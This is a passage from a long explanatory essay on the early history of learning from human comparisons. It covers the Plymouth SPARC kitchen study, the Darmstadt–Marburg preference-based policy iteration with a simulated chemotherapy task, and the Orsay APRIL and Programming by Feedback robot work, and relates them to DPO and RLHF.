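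The Plymouth team's rule gives silence a definite meaning, which it doesn't have in ordinary teaching. Austermann's students often said nothing after a good action but nearly always reacted to a mistake, so their silence was usually a good sign. In North America, Loftin, Peng and colleagues noted in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015) that users may be more likely to reward explicitly than to punish. Silence from such a teacher is more likely to be a bad sign. They therefore modelled different teachers' strategies, whereas the Plymouth team gave everyone the same rule.

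The team tested SPARC in a simulated kitchen that Thomaz and Breazeal had designed. A virtual robot had to bake a cake in six stages, such as putting the bowl on the table and mixing the ingredients. Many actions, such as putting the spoon in the oven, ended the attempt in failure. Forty people, most of whom knew little about robotics or machine learning, used both SPARC and a version of Thomaz and Breazeal's method, with half starting on each. In the older method, the teacher rated each action after the robot did it. The teacher could also point the robot towards an object, so the robot did not learn from rewards alone.

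Participants had three sessions with each method and could teach for up to 25 minutes per session. With SPARC, 79 of the 120 sessions produced a robot that could bake the cake on its own. With the older method, only five of the 40 participants ever got the robot to do this. The table shows the results for the method each participant used first, then the results for one of the researchers, who taught the robot five times with each method using the best possible strategy.

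| Measure | SPARC | Rewards and hints |
|---|---|---|
| Median teaching time, first session | 9.0 minutes | 16.3 minutes |
| Median teaching time, third session | 2.5 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Average workload reported (lower is easier) | 9.0 | 12.9 |
| Researcher's average teaching time | 0.6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Researcher's average number of failures during teaching | 0 | 3.2 |

The researcher's results are the best evidence for the safety argument. He succeeded every time with both methods, but with the older one he could not stop the robot from making serious mistakes while it learned. By their last session with SPARC, more than half of the ordinary participants also taught the task without any failures. Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred SPARC, and half of all participants mentioned control or giving instructions as a reason. Ten people found the older method more natural, some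 because the robot seemed to learn from its mistakes.

It is less clear that announcing actions in advance made the difference. SPARC also let teachers command every action, whereas the hints in the older method covered only objects and could not send the robot to another part of the kitchen. Giving both groups the same commands would have been a fairer test of timing. Senft and colleagues acknowledged that a robot could have replayed the teacher's choices without a learning algorithm. They argued that learning still helped the robot remove unnecessary loops and continue from any point in the sequence it had been taught.

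The older method also did much worse than it had in Thomaz and Breazeal's original study, where only one of 13 participants failed. The participants in that study knew more about machine learning. The Plymouth team had to rebuild the software from the published description, and their learning algorithm did not pass rewards back to earlier actions. This omission probably hurt the older method more, because its teachers could not specify each step directly. Senft and colleagues attributed much of the failure to participants who did not reward correct actions consistently.

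SPARC doesn't assume that feedback must come after the action, and it doesn't rely on people remembering to praise. But it needs a teacher who knows what the robot should do and watches it constantly. If the teacher looks away for two seconds, the robot carries out a bad action and counts the silence as approval. Some robots got stuck moving left and right because their teachers had let both moves pass, and the teachers then had to guide them out by hand.

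A teacher's workload should fall as the robot improves, since good suggestions need no correction. In this study, more than a third of participants let the robot complete the whole cake without any commands before they declared it ready. But the virtual kitchen paused for each decision, which wouldn't happen in a real conversation with a patient. At the time of publication, the team was preparing an experiment in which events would continue while the teacher was deciding. The EU funded the work through its DREAM project and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie project DoRoThy.

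## German work on learning from comparisons without numerical rewards

The Plymouth robot learned from rewards whose sizes its designers had made up. In Germany, a group at the universities of Darmstadt and Marburg worked on reinforcement learning that needs no numerical rewards. The group presented a first version in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) at a conference in Athens, where the Orsay group also presented its first preference-based method. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) set out the full framework with two case studies.

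### A score for a patient's death

Their main example was a simulated cancer treatment that Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng had designed in 2009. A policy chooses a dose of chemotherapy between 0 and 1 once a month for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but increases toxicity, the harm the drug does to the patient. To train a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues had to choose four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a patient's death, and they acknowledged that these choices strongly influenced the results.

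The score of −60 determines how much improvement in other outcomes would offset a death. If a much smaller tumour earned 6 points, for example, one extra death would cancel out the points from shrinking ten patients' tumours. With a score of −600, it would cancel out the points from a hundred. Fürnkranz and colleagues considered any such number arbitrary and thought that people would always argue about it.

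They replaced the scores with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment:

- If the patient survives only one of them, that one is better.
- If the patient dies in both, neither is better.
- If the patient survives both, one is better only if it does at least as well on both the final size of the tumour and the highest toxicity during the six months, and strictly better on one of them.

A program applied this rule, so the teacher was a simulated one. No doctor compared any treatments.

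### Treatments that cannot be ranked

The last part of the rule leaves many pairs of treatments unranked. In the simulation, the monthly changes are

change in tumour size = 0.15 × toxicity − 1.2 × (dose − 0.5)

change in toxicity = 0.1 × tumour size + 1.2 × (dose − 0.5),

where the toxicity and tumour size on the right are the current or the starting values, whichever are larger. Consider a man who starts with a tumour of size 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. After a month on the maximum dose of 1.0, his tumour has shrunk to 0.98 and his toxicity has risen to 1.25. On a low dose of 0.1, his tumour would have grown to 2.06 and his toxicity would have fallen to 0.17.

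In this model, the patient's risk of dying depends only on the sum of tumour size and toxicity. That sum is the same after either dose, so his chance of dying that month is about 14% in both cases and does not settle which dose is better. To rank the doses, somebody has to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth, and two patients could reasonably disagree. Fürnkranz and colleagues call such outcomes incomparable, and their program records no preference between them.

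Two outcomes can be incomparable without being equally good. Suppose doctors find a way to give the high dose with a toxicity of 1.20 instead of 1.25. The new version is better than the old one, but it is still incomparable with the low dose. If "incomparable" meant "equally good", the low dose would be as good as both versions of the high dose, even though one is better than the other. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent incomparability, because it gives each outcome a score, and any two scores are either equal or ranked.

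Choosing between policies also becomes harder. A policy can produce a different trajectory each time it runs, and without numerical rewards, policies can't be compared by their average reward. Fürnkranz and colleagues counted policy A as at least as good as policy B if, for every trajectory, A is at least as likely as B to produce one at least as good. Often neither policy passes this test against the other, so there may be no single best policy, only a set of policies that no other policy beats.

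### Ranking actions by their consequences

The group's algorithm, preference-based policy iteration, works as follows.

1. The program starts with a random policy and picks a sample of situations.
2. In each situation, it simulates every available action several times, each time following the current policy to the end.
3. It compares the resulting trajectories for each pair of actions. If one action wins clearly more often, the program records that this action is preferable in that situation.
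4. It trains a label ranker on these records. A label ranker is a model that takes a description of a situation and puts the available actions in order, from most to least promising.
5. The new policy takes the top-ranked action in every situation. The program goes back to step 2 with this policy, and stops when the policy hardly changes or after ten rounds.

In the cancer task, the program simulated ten pairs of treatment courses for each pair of doses. If one dose won nine of the ten comparisons, the program recorded a preference for it. A split of six to four could easily be chance, so it recorded no preference.

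The label ranker contains one small model for each pair of actions, and each model splits one vote between its two actions. Suppose that for one patient the split is 0.7 to 0.3 between a high and a medium dose, 0.6 to 0.4 between high and low, and 0.8 to 0.2 between medium and low. The high dose gets 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 votes, the medium dose 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and the low dose 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the policy gives the high dose.

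This vote always produces a complete order, so the program allows for incomparability when it collects data but not when it picks a dose. If the records contain no preference between a high and a low dose for a certain kind of patient, the vote still ranks them, based on what the models have learned from other patients and other pairs of doses. Nobody has chosen the resulting trade-off, whereas a doctor who disagreed with the −60 could at least find it and change it.

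Counting wins also ignores how much is at stake in each comparison. One treatment might lead to a slightly smaller tumour and slightly lower toxicity in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth kill a patient who would have survived the alternative. It would win nine to one, and the program would record a preference for it. Wirth and colleagues noted in their 2017 survey that a learner could give more weight to comparisons involving dangerous trajectories, but that every existing method weighted all comparisons equally. Setting those weights would bring back the kind of number the German group wanted to avoid.

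The algorithm also has a practical limit, because it must be able to return to the same situation to try each action. A simulator can replay the same month of a patient's treatment with four different doses, which a hospital cannot do. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledged that this was a strong requirement and planned to relax it.

### Results on two control problems and the cancer task

The first case study used ordinary numerical rewards so that the group could compare its algorithm with an earlier one by Lagoudakis and Parr. In one task, the program pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. In the other, it rocks a car back and forth to get it out of a steep valley. The earlier algorithm learns from a situation only if one action is clearly better than all the others. The new one can use any clear difference between two actions, even two bad ones. This matters more when there are many actions,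 because when actions are similar, one is rarely clearly better than the rest.

| Task | Number of actions | Situations the earlier algorithm could use | Situations the new algorithm could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pole | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| Pole | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Car | 5 | 23% | 51% |
| Car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran each algorithm on each task with 75 combinations of settings, ten times per combination. As the number of actions grew, the earlier algorithm found a good policy less often, while the new one's success rate stayed about the same. They also tested a version that used a label ranker but learned only from comparisons involving the best action. Its success rate also fell, so the new algorithm's advantage came from the extra comparisons, not from the ranker.

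They also found it useful to compare many actions in the same situation. With ten simulated actions, a program can obtain up to 20 comparisons by trying five in each of two situations, but only five by trying two in each of five situations.

For the cancer task, the program trained on 1,000 simulated patients with four possible doses, and the researchers tested its policy on 200 new patients. The policy led to significantly fewer deaths than picking doses at random or giving everyone any one of the four doses. No mixture of the fixed doses, such as a low dose for half the patients and a high dose for the rest, did better on both tumour size and toxicity.

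These were weak baselines, since none of them took the patient's condition into account. The researchers did not compare their policy with one trained on Zhao and colleagues' scores, so the study shows that a program can learn a sensible treatment without a score for death, but not that it learns a better one that way. They also ranked the policies by deaths instead of reporting the death rates, which makes the size of the improvement hard to judge.

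### Racing policies against each other

Two members of the group, Hüllermeier and Cheng, next worked with Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and Weng on a method that compares whole policies, publishing a first version in 2013 and a longer account in 2014. According to Wirth and Fürnkranz's preliminary survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the method uses an evolutionary search like Herdy's, in which comparisons of trajectories determine which candidate policies shape the next batch.

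The new element was a statistical rule for when to stop asking about a candidate. The program records the share of comparisons each policy has won and calculates a margin of error with a formula called the Hoeffding bound. After n comparisons, the true win rate lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one, except with a probability of at most δ. At the usual 95% level (δ = 0.05), the margin is 19 percentage points after 50 comparisons and 10 points after 200. Once even the most favourable estimate for a candidate is too low, it drops out of the race, and the remaining comparisons go to the policies that are still close.

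The margins shrink slowly, and comparisons between old policies do not help to judge new ones. Wirth and colleagues therefore concluded that the method needs a large number of comparisons, which is a serious drawback when people have to make them. Busa-Fekete and colleagues dealt with incomparable trajectories by giving each side half a win. This treats them as equally good, which is a simplification, as the example of the two chemotherapy doses shows, but it was more than others had managed. According to Wirth and colleagues, no method that learned a utility could handle incomparable outcomes by producing a set of policies with different trade-offs.

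Wirth and Fürnkranz pointed out that win rates between policies can form a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Suppose each of three policies produces one of three numbered outcomes at random, and a higher number is always better.

| Policy | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 |

Policy A beats B in five of the nine pairings, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. The person judging the outcomes is consistent, but no policy beats both of the others. The racing method avoids this problem by adding up each policy's win rates against its rivals, which here gives a three-way tie. Circular preferences later became a problem for language models too.

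### Chess annotations as comparisons

In the 2012 case studies, programs determined which outcomes were better. To work with human judgements, Wirth and Fürnkranz used databases of chess games in which experts had marked moves and positions with standard symbols. Move symbols range from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and position symbols range from a decisive advantage for White to one for Black. According to HKHLR's *Preference Based Reinforcement Learning*, a project summary from a high-performance computing network, the researchers used the symbols only to make comparisons, because two annotators may judge the same position differently.

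If an annotator marks one possible move in a position as dubious, another as a mistake and a third as a blunder, the program gets three comparisons without anyone having to score a blunder in points. But the symbols for moves measure something different from the symbols for positions. An excellent move may only save a player from immediate defeat, and a player who misses a checkmate may still have a winning position.

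Preference-based policy iteration could not use these annotations directly, because it has to generate and compare its own trajectories. Wirth and Fürnkranz instead learned a utility for chess positions, defined as a weighted sum of features. They chose the weights so that positions the annotators preferred would generally score higher. The program then picked the move that led to the highest-scoring position.

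Wirth and colleagues report that the results came close to those of a nearly optimal handwritten scoring formula. The formula had only 15 features, but the best results required 2.12 million comparisons, or more than 140,000 for each weight. In his doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Wirth concluded that noise was the most serious problem with human preferences. The 2017 survey suggests using such data to find a first solution that another method can then refine.

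The chess program did use numbers, but it inferred them from people's choices. This answers the objection that somebody had invented the −60, but not the objection that some outcomes are incomparable, because every position still gets a place on a single scale. Assuming a single scale is fairly harmless in chess, where everybody agrees that the aim is to win, but much less so when a patient has to choose between a smaller tumour and fewer side effects.

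### Three things to learn from comparisons

The 2017 survey sorts the field's methods by what the program learns from people's comparisons. The last column of this table adds methods that researchers later used to train language models.

| What the program learns | Methods from this period | Later methods for text |
|---|---|---|
| A policy, directly | Racing policies against each other | Direct preference optimisation |
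| A preference relation, which predicts the better of two options | Preference-based policy iteration | Nash learning from human feedback |
| A utility, which scores each option separately | Chess annotations, the Orsay robots, the 2017 experiment | RLHF with a reward model |

Utilities were already the most popular choice, accounting for 11 of the 15 entries in the survey's overview of algorithms, with two entries for each of the other approaches. A utility can score behaviour that nobody has judged, so the program can try thousands of new trajectories without asking a person about each one. A preference relation can also make predictions about new options, but only by comparing them in pairs. Unlike a utility, it can represent a person whose preferences are circular. Racing uses neither kind of model, so the program needs new comparisons for each new batch of policies.

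Some methods do not fit into one row. Wirth and Fürnkranz's preliminary survey listed preference-based policy iteration among the methods that assign values, because it treats the outcome of each comparison as a relative value of 1 or 0. The 2017 survey placed it under preference relations instead. Direct preference optimisation is also hard to classify, because it trains the language model itself on comparisons but its derivation starts from a utility.

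### How far the comparison with direct preference optimisation holds

In his 2024 talk, Akrour grouped the 2012 algorithm with direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. He contrasted both with methods that first learn rewards from preferences and then apply reinforcement learning, such as those in his own work at Orsay and the 2017 experiment.

Both methods take an important shortcut by using comparisons as training examples for the model that chooses what to do, without training a separate reward model. They otherwise differ in several ways.

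Direct preference optimisation relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer an implied score and so makes any two answers comparable. The 2012 framework was meant for cases in which some pairs cannot be compared. Direct preference optimisation therefore lacks the feature that most distinguished the German work from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Preference-based policy iteration compares trajectories that differ in one action and then follow the same policy, so it is fairly clear that this action caused the difference. Two answers from a language model may differ in every sentence, and a preference between them does not show which sentence mattered. The 2012 algorithm also generates new trajectories after every update, whereas direct preference optimisation in its basic form learns from a fixed collection of comparisons. Direct preference optimisation limits how far the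 model can move from a reference policy, while the 2012 algorithm replaces its policy in each round without such a limit.

The label ranker could not have worked for text in its original form. It needs six pairwise models to rank four doses, but would need about 1.25 billion to rank the 50,000 word fragments a language model chooses among. Fürnkranz and colleagues advised against using this kind of ranker when there are very many actions.

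Akrour's grouping therefore accurately describes the order of the work, but the two methods have little mathematics in common, and the grouping is not evidence that one came from the other. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that for a long time hardly anybody learned policies directly from human feedback, until the idea attracted new interest, especially for language models. This gap makes it more likely that the idea reappeared independently than that it was passed down through continuous research.

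### From the Darmstadt and Marburg group to a survey of RLHF

The German work was mostly publicly funded. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of academic research, supported the 2012 framework. It also supported the 2017 survey, through a grant to Fürnkranz and through a national programme called Autonomous Learning. The survey received further money from the EU's RoMaNS project. The DFG and the Technical University of Darmstadt funded Wirth's doctorate. Publicly run computing centres in Frankfurt and Darmstadt provided processing time.

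The clearest link to RLHF research is the people involved. Hüllermeier, who had worked on both the 2012 framework and the racing method, moved to LMU Munich, where he wrote the RLHF survey with Kaufmann, Bengs and Weng. Weng had also worked on the racing method and was by then at Duke Kunshan University in China. The four released the survey in 2023, and the journal version appeared in 2025. The survey mainly covers research published after 2017 and refers readers to the Darmstadt survey for earlier work. These connections show continuity among the researchers who study and classify these methods, but not that the companies training language models used the German algorithms.

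Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF more broadly than preference-based reinforcement learning. Besides comparisons and rankings, their definition covers ratings, corrections, written feedback and unintended reactions, so it can include the signals that the ATR and Plymouth robots used. But their survey concentrates on methods that learn a reward model, partly because researchers can test such a model separately and use it to train on behaviour that nobody has labelled. One of the inventors of preference-based policy iteration co-wrote the survey, but that method has no reward model and so falls outside the survey's main scope.

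## Swarm robots at Orsay that ask which behaviour is better

The algorithm from Darmstadt and Marburg needed a simulator that could return to the same situation and try each action in turn. At Orsay, near Paris, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag wanted to train robots that nobody could simulate well. Between 2011 and 2014 they developed a method in which the robot performs a run, a person judges whether it was better than the best run so far, and the robot uses that judgement to choose what to show next. They aimed to use only a few dozen judgements, or a couple of hundred at most.

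### Why a swarm rules out rewards and demonstrations

The Orsay researchers had in mind the robots of Symbrion, a European swarm project. The University of York (2008), one of the partners, described robots slightly larger than a sugar cube that would join into a single body and might eventually help to rescue earthquake victims. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists hazardous environments and space as the main intended uses.

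Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag argued in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) that simulating a swarm was impractical because the computation required grows faster than the number of robots. They also noted that cheap robots differ from one another because of manufacturing tolerances, so a policy that works in the simulator may fail on the real machines.

Writing a reward function is hard because the goal is defined for the whole swarm, while the policy controls a single robot. The researchers compared the problem to designing an ant, where somebody may know what the colony should achieve without knowing which rule each ant has to follow. Demonstrations fail for a similar reason. A person would have to act as one tiny robot among many, with its wheels and short-range sensors, and would have to know the right behaviour, which usually nobody knows. But a person watching the robots can often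 see whether they are getting better.

Public funding for most of this work is well documented. According to the papers from 2011 to 2013, Symbrion paid for Akrour's position, and two of them also credit a Franco-Japanese project of the French research agency ANR. *SYMBRION*, a contract record from LRI, the Orsay computer-science laboratory, lists Schoenauer as the local leader and Inria as the manager of the money. The contract ended in January 2013, and *Programming by Feedback*, which appeared in 2014, has no funding acknowledgement.

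### Show, compare, update, practise

The method repeats four steps.

1. The robot carries out a policy in front of the teacher.
2. The teacher says whether this run was better or worse than the best one so far.
3. The program updates its estimate of the teacher's utility.
4. The robot practises alone, scores its attempts with the estimated utility, and picks the next policy to show.

Comparing each run with the best so far halves what the teacher has to watch, because only one of the two runs is new. But the teacher has to remember the earlier run, and the most informative pair may not include it. The 2011 version was more demanding, because the teacher had to place each new run in a ranking of all the earlier ones. Placing a 39th run would take five or six comparisons.

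Because of the fourth step, the robot could discard most of its bad ideas without showing them to anyone, unlike in basic interactive evolution.

Akrour and colleagues tested this in a maze. A robot with eight infrared sensors, each with a range of 6 centimetres, had to reach the far end. It got there after showing the teacher 39 policies on average, whereas an evolutionary search in which the teacher judged every candidate needed 140. In a second task, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the method needed about a tenth as many judgements as the evolutionary search.

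The method saved the teacher time but made the robot practise more. In the maze, the robot tried 70 policies on its own between questions, each for up to 2,000 steps. Reaching the goal therefore took more than 2,500 practice runs that no teacher saw, compared with 140 runs in total for the evolutionary search. This makes sense when people's time is scarce, but so many runs would wear out a real robot's motors and drain its battery. The group did not face that problem in 2011 because, to let others reproduce its experiments, it ran them in a simulator with a program in place of the teacher.

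### Why the program judges behaviour and not network weights

The maze robot's policy was a small neural network, a formula with 121 adjustable numbers called weights that turned sensor readings into motor commands. Looking for patterns in those weights, such as "policies with a high 17th weight tend to win", is a poor way to learn the teacher's utility, because the teacher judges only the robot's runs, and two nearly identical sets of weights can produce completely different runs. A tiny change in one weight can make the robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right and end up in a different part of the maze.

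The group therefore described each policy by the sensor and motor readings recorded while the robot followed it. At every step, the program compared the new readings with the kinds it had already stored. If they were close to one of these, it counted them as another example of that kind. If not, it stored them as a new kind. It then described each run by the share of time the robot had spent in each kind.

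Suppose a robot has identified three kinds of situation: a light ahead, open floor, and a wall close by. It might spend 40% of a run in the first, 40% in the second and 20% in the third. The program gives each situation a weight, multiplies each share by its weight, and adds the results to get the run's utility. If the weights are 1 for the light, 0 for open floor and −1 for the wall, the utility is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. When two runs are compared, the one judged better should have the higher utility, and the program looks for weights that fit all the comparisons so far.

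Nobody has to tell the robot what a wall is, which suited a swarm that might work in unfamiliar places. In the maze, the program needed far fewer judgements than the evolutionary search when it learned from behaviour, but it had no advantage over that search when it learned from the network's weights.

The description does not record the order of events, so a robot that visits a charging point and then a wall looks the same as one that does the reverse. It also cannot distinguish places that produce the same readings, such as all the spots far from a wall in the maze. Finer distinctions help, but they make the number of situations grow exponentially.

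### Choosing a question worth asking

A robot that always shows the run it expects the teacher to like best learns slowly, because the answer is predictable. One that shows strange behaviour learns more but may waste the teacher's time. The 2011 version dealt with this by adding a bonus for runs that differed from earlier ones. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced the bonus with a criterion called expected utility of selection, which Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier had developed for online recommendations. (APRIL stands for Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning.)

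After a few answers, many different utilities still fit what the teacher has said. For each of them, the program asks how good the teacher's preferred run would be if the new run were compared with the best so far. It then averages the results:

expected utility of selection = average over plausible utilities of max(utility of the new run, utility of the best run so far).

Suppose only two utilities remain plausible for the earlier robot with three situations, and they are equally probable. The teacher wants the robot either to face the light or to cover open floor, and utility is the share of time it spends facing the light in the first case and on open floor in the second. In the best run so far, the robot spent 40% of its time facing the light and 40% on open floor, so the run has a utility of 0.4 either way. The robot can now show one of three new runs.

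| New run | Utility if the teacher wants light | Utility if the teacher wants open floor | Plain average | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half light, half open floor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% light, 10% wall | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 45% light, 55% wall | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.425 |

The first run has the highest plain average, but the teacher would prefer it to the old one whichever goal is right, so the robot would not learn the goal from the answer. With the second run, the robot would learn the goal from either answer. If the teacher wants light, the robot gains a run worth 0.9. If not, the teacher keeps the old run, worth 0.4, so the average is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65.

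The third run would settle it just as well, but scores much lower because even a favourable answer gains very little. The criterion therefore rewards information about the teacher's utility only as far as it helps to find a good policy, which was the group's goal.

A real robot may have discovered up to a thousand kinds of situation, which would make averaging over every plausible set of weights too slow. APRIL instead worked out two sets of weights for each candidate run, one as if the teacher had preferred the new run and one as if the teacher had preferred the old one. It gave more importance to the answer that fitted more easily with the teacher's earlier answers. In artificial tests with 10 to 100 dimensions, this shortcut performed about as well as averaging over thousands of samples. However, its advantage over picking questions at random shrank as the number of dimensions grew, so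 such criteria may help less with much larger models.

### Fifteen answers against one demonstration

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL mainly on two problems, the car that has to rock its way out of a valley and a version of the simulated cancer treatment that the German group had used. They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from a good demonstration, and with a standard evolutionary search. They averaged the results over 101 repetitions.

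| Method | Mountain car | Cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Good policy after about 7 rounds | Good policy in the second round |
| APRIL | Caught up after about 15 answers | Caught up after about 15 answers |
| Evolutionary search | Did not catch up | Did not catch up |

Sebag concluded in her 2013 talk that a demonstration of the target behaviour is worth about 15 bits of feedback. That is strikingly few, since the demonstration was the best of 1,000 trajectories, but the result comes from only two small problems. Each bit also takes human effort, because somebody has to watch a complete run, and Sebag admitted that this is boring when the runs are long.

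A program again simulated the teacher. In the cancer task it preferred whichever treatment ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. Unlike the German group's rule, this one could rank any two treatments, which made the task easier for APRIL. It also restored the kind of trade-off the German group had objected to, but in the simulated teacher, so the learner had to discover it.

### The researchers as fallible teachers

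APRIL treated every answer as correct. This assumption failed when the group moved from simulated teachers to a real robot. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) describes a trial in which an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a low-resolution camera, had to drive up to a stationary robot whose lights were on. This was a first step towards the docking that Symbrion needed.

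After the robot had driven for 80 time steps, the teacher compared the run with the best so far, triggering the robot's front sensors for "better", its back sensors for "worse" or its side sensors for neither. The researchers added the third answer because some pairs of runs were equally useless. The program took this answer to mean that the two runs had equal utility, which is a stronger claim than the German group's "incomparable".

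After five answers from a teacher, each of five training sessions had produced a policy that reached the other robot. The teachers were the researchers, and they made mistakes. In one session, a teacher preferred a run that had spent much less time at the goal. The program then rated having nothing in sight above every other situation, and the robot behaved wrongly until the next answer corrected the error.

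The quick success was partly due to knowledge the researchers had built in. They divided the camera's view by hand into 16 situations, 15 of them combinations of distance and direction to the other robot, and gave the program a table of how its actions led from one situation to the next. The 2011 paper had ruled out this sort of knowledge on the grounds that a swarm robot would not have it. In a harder simulated test, on a grid of 25 squares, a quarter of the training runs had still not produced the target behaviour after 60 answers. The group partly blamed the simulated teacher's rule, which rewarded reaching the goal early but did not distinguish between touching it and staying there.

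### A model of the teacher's mistakes

*Programming by Feedback* and the earlier workshop paper *Interactive Robot Education* dealt with errors by assuming, as the Bradley–Terry model does, that bigger gaps in utility are easier to judge. If z is the size of the gap and δ is a threshold,

P(correct answer) = 1/2 + z / (2δ) if z is below δ, and 1 if z is δ or more.

The teacher guesses when there is no gap. The chance of a correct answer rises linearly with the gap up to the threshold, beyond which the teacher is always right. A higher threshold describes a less competent teacher. The table compares this model with the Bradley–Terry model, using a threshold of 2 so that both curves have the same slope at zero gap.

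| Utility gap | Orsay model, threshold 2 | Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 62% |
| 1 | 75% | 73% |
| 2 | 100% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% |

The two models are almost the same for small gaps. At a gap of 2, the Bradley–Terry teacher gets one comparison in eight wrong, while the Orsay teacher makes no mistakes.

The group chose the straight line mainly for convenience. The threshold is in the same units as the utility, so it is easy to interpret, and the program can allow for not knowing it. Akrour and colleagues assumed that the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and some maximum M, with every value equally likely. Averaging over these values gives a short formula:

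P(correct answer) = 1/2 + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / z)) for gaps up to M.

If M is 2, the chance of a correct answer is about 80% at a gap of 0.5 and 100% at a gap of 2. The researchers also let the threshold change from one answer to the next. With a single fixed threshold, one large mistake by an otherwise consistent teacher could permanently prevent the program from learning what the teacher wanted. A changing threshold also suits a teacher who gets tired or changes their mind, or several people who take turns.

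The model assigns zero probability to a wrong answer when the gap is M or more, so a single such answer would permanently rule out the teacher's real utility. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a mistake of any size is unlikely but possible, and later answers can outweigh it. A cautious designer would therefore set M high.

The group also proved that the program loses little by choosing its questions as if the teacher never made mistakes, and allowing for mistakes only when it learns from the answers. By the group's measure, the loss is at most about a twentieth of M per question.

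No version of the model can distinguish a teacher who reliably prefers the wrong behaviour from a competent one, because the teacher's answers are its only data.

### How distrust produces mistakes

In the grid world, the researchers found that setting M high has a drawback. They set the simulated teacher's M separately from the value the learner assumed. A teacher with an M of 0.25 was quite reliable. Some learners assumed that value, while others assumed 0.5 or 1 and so underestimated the teacher's reliability.

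Underestimating the teacher slowed learning, as one would expect, because the learner gave each answer less weight. Surprisingly, the same teacher also made more mistakes when underestimated.

1. A distrustful learner changes its estimate only slightly after each answer.
2. Its next run is therefore not much better than the last, and the two are close in utility.
3. Close comparisons are the ones teachers get wrong, so the next answer is more likely to mislead it.

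When a learner trusted the same teacher, the runs improved quickly, the differences became easier to see, and the error rate fell fast. Akrour and colleagues called this a cumulative advantage or disadvantage, and stressed the importance of starting the teaching well.

This result matters in practice to anyone who measures how reliable their teachers are. An error rate depends on the questions as well as on the person answering them, so it is unfair to blame a teacher for mistakes that better questions would have prevented.

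The evidence for the lesson is narrower than the lesson itself. The simulated teacher's errors depended only on the gap in utility, so part of the result follows from how the researchers built the teacher. A person might also make mistakes because a run is long or unfamiliar, or because they were looking at the wrong thing. Every learner in the experiment judged the teacher either correctly or too harshly, so the experiment cannot show where trust becomes dangerous. Akrour and colleagues' conference poster on the work advised trusting the expert only to a limited extent, while warning that distrust increases mistakes. Their experiments support the warning about distrust better than the advice to limit trust.

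### How many answers each task took

*Programming by Feedback* reported results on four tasks, the last of them on a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall.

| Task | Goal | Answers needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Reach the best of 25 squares | About 30 |
| Cart-pole | Move a cart so that a pole on it stays upright | 2 |
| Bicycle | Ride without falling over | 15 |
| Nao with 13 states | Reach a target posture, such as a raised hand | 10 |
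| Nao with 20 states | Reach a posture that takes more moves | 24 |

Although riding a bicycle seems harder than walking across a small grid, it took half as many answers. This was mostly because of how the program described behaviour. In the grid world, it recorded the share of time spent on each square but not which squares were next to each other. When an answer made one square look promising, the program could not infer anything about the neighbouring squares.

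For the pole, the description had only nine features, each measuring how much time the pole spent near a certain angle and speed. One was centred close to the balanced position, so the program mainly had to learn that this feature mattered. The bicycle was easy to judge because policies tended either to crash within 300 steps or to stay upright for all 30,000.

The Nao's two results differ for another reason. Each run lasted ten moves. The easier posture took at least five, which left room for detours. The harder one took all ten, so a single wasted move kept the robot from reaching it.

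The nearest comparison is a method published in 2012 by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, a team in the United States, which asked people to compare short clips instead of whole runs. The Orsay group reported that their method needed about 15 questions for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. Akrour and colleagues thought the Orsay method did better because it learned a utility for behaviour, which involved about a fifth as many numbers as the American team's policies. The comparison is only rough because the experimental set-ups were not identical.

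The counts also leave out what the robot learned without a teacher. For the pole, the program had a model of how the cart moved, built from 33,000 recorded steps, and for the bicycle it had a complete simulator. The grid world and the Nao each used 1,000 recorded moves. A few answers were enough because the program could already predict fairly well what its actions would do, so people only had to indicate which results they wanted.

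### What the small numbers rest on

Programs took the place of human teachers in the experiments with the maze, the mountain road, the cancer simulation, the grid world, the pole and the bicycle. They followed a fixed rule, boredom did not affect their answers, and any errors followed the same formula that the learner used to interpret those answers. Because the learner's assumptions about its teacher were correct by design, the number of answers it needed was probably close to the minimum.

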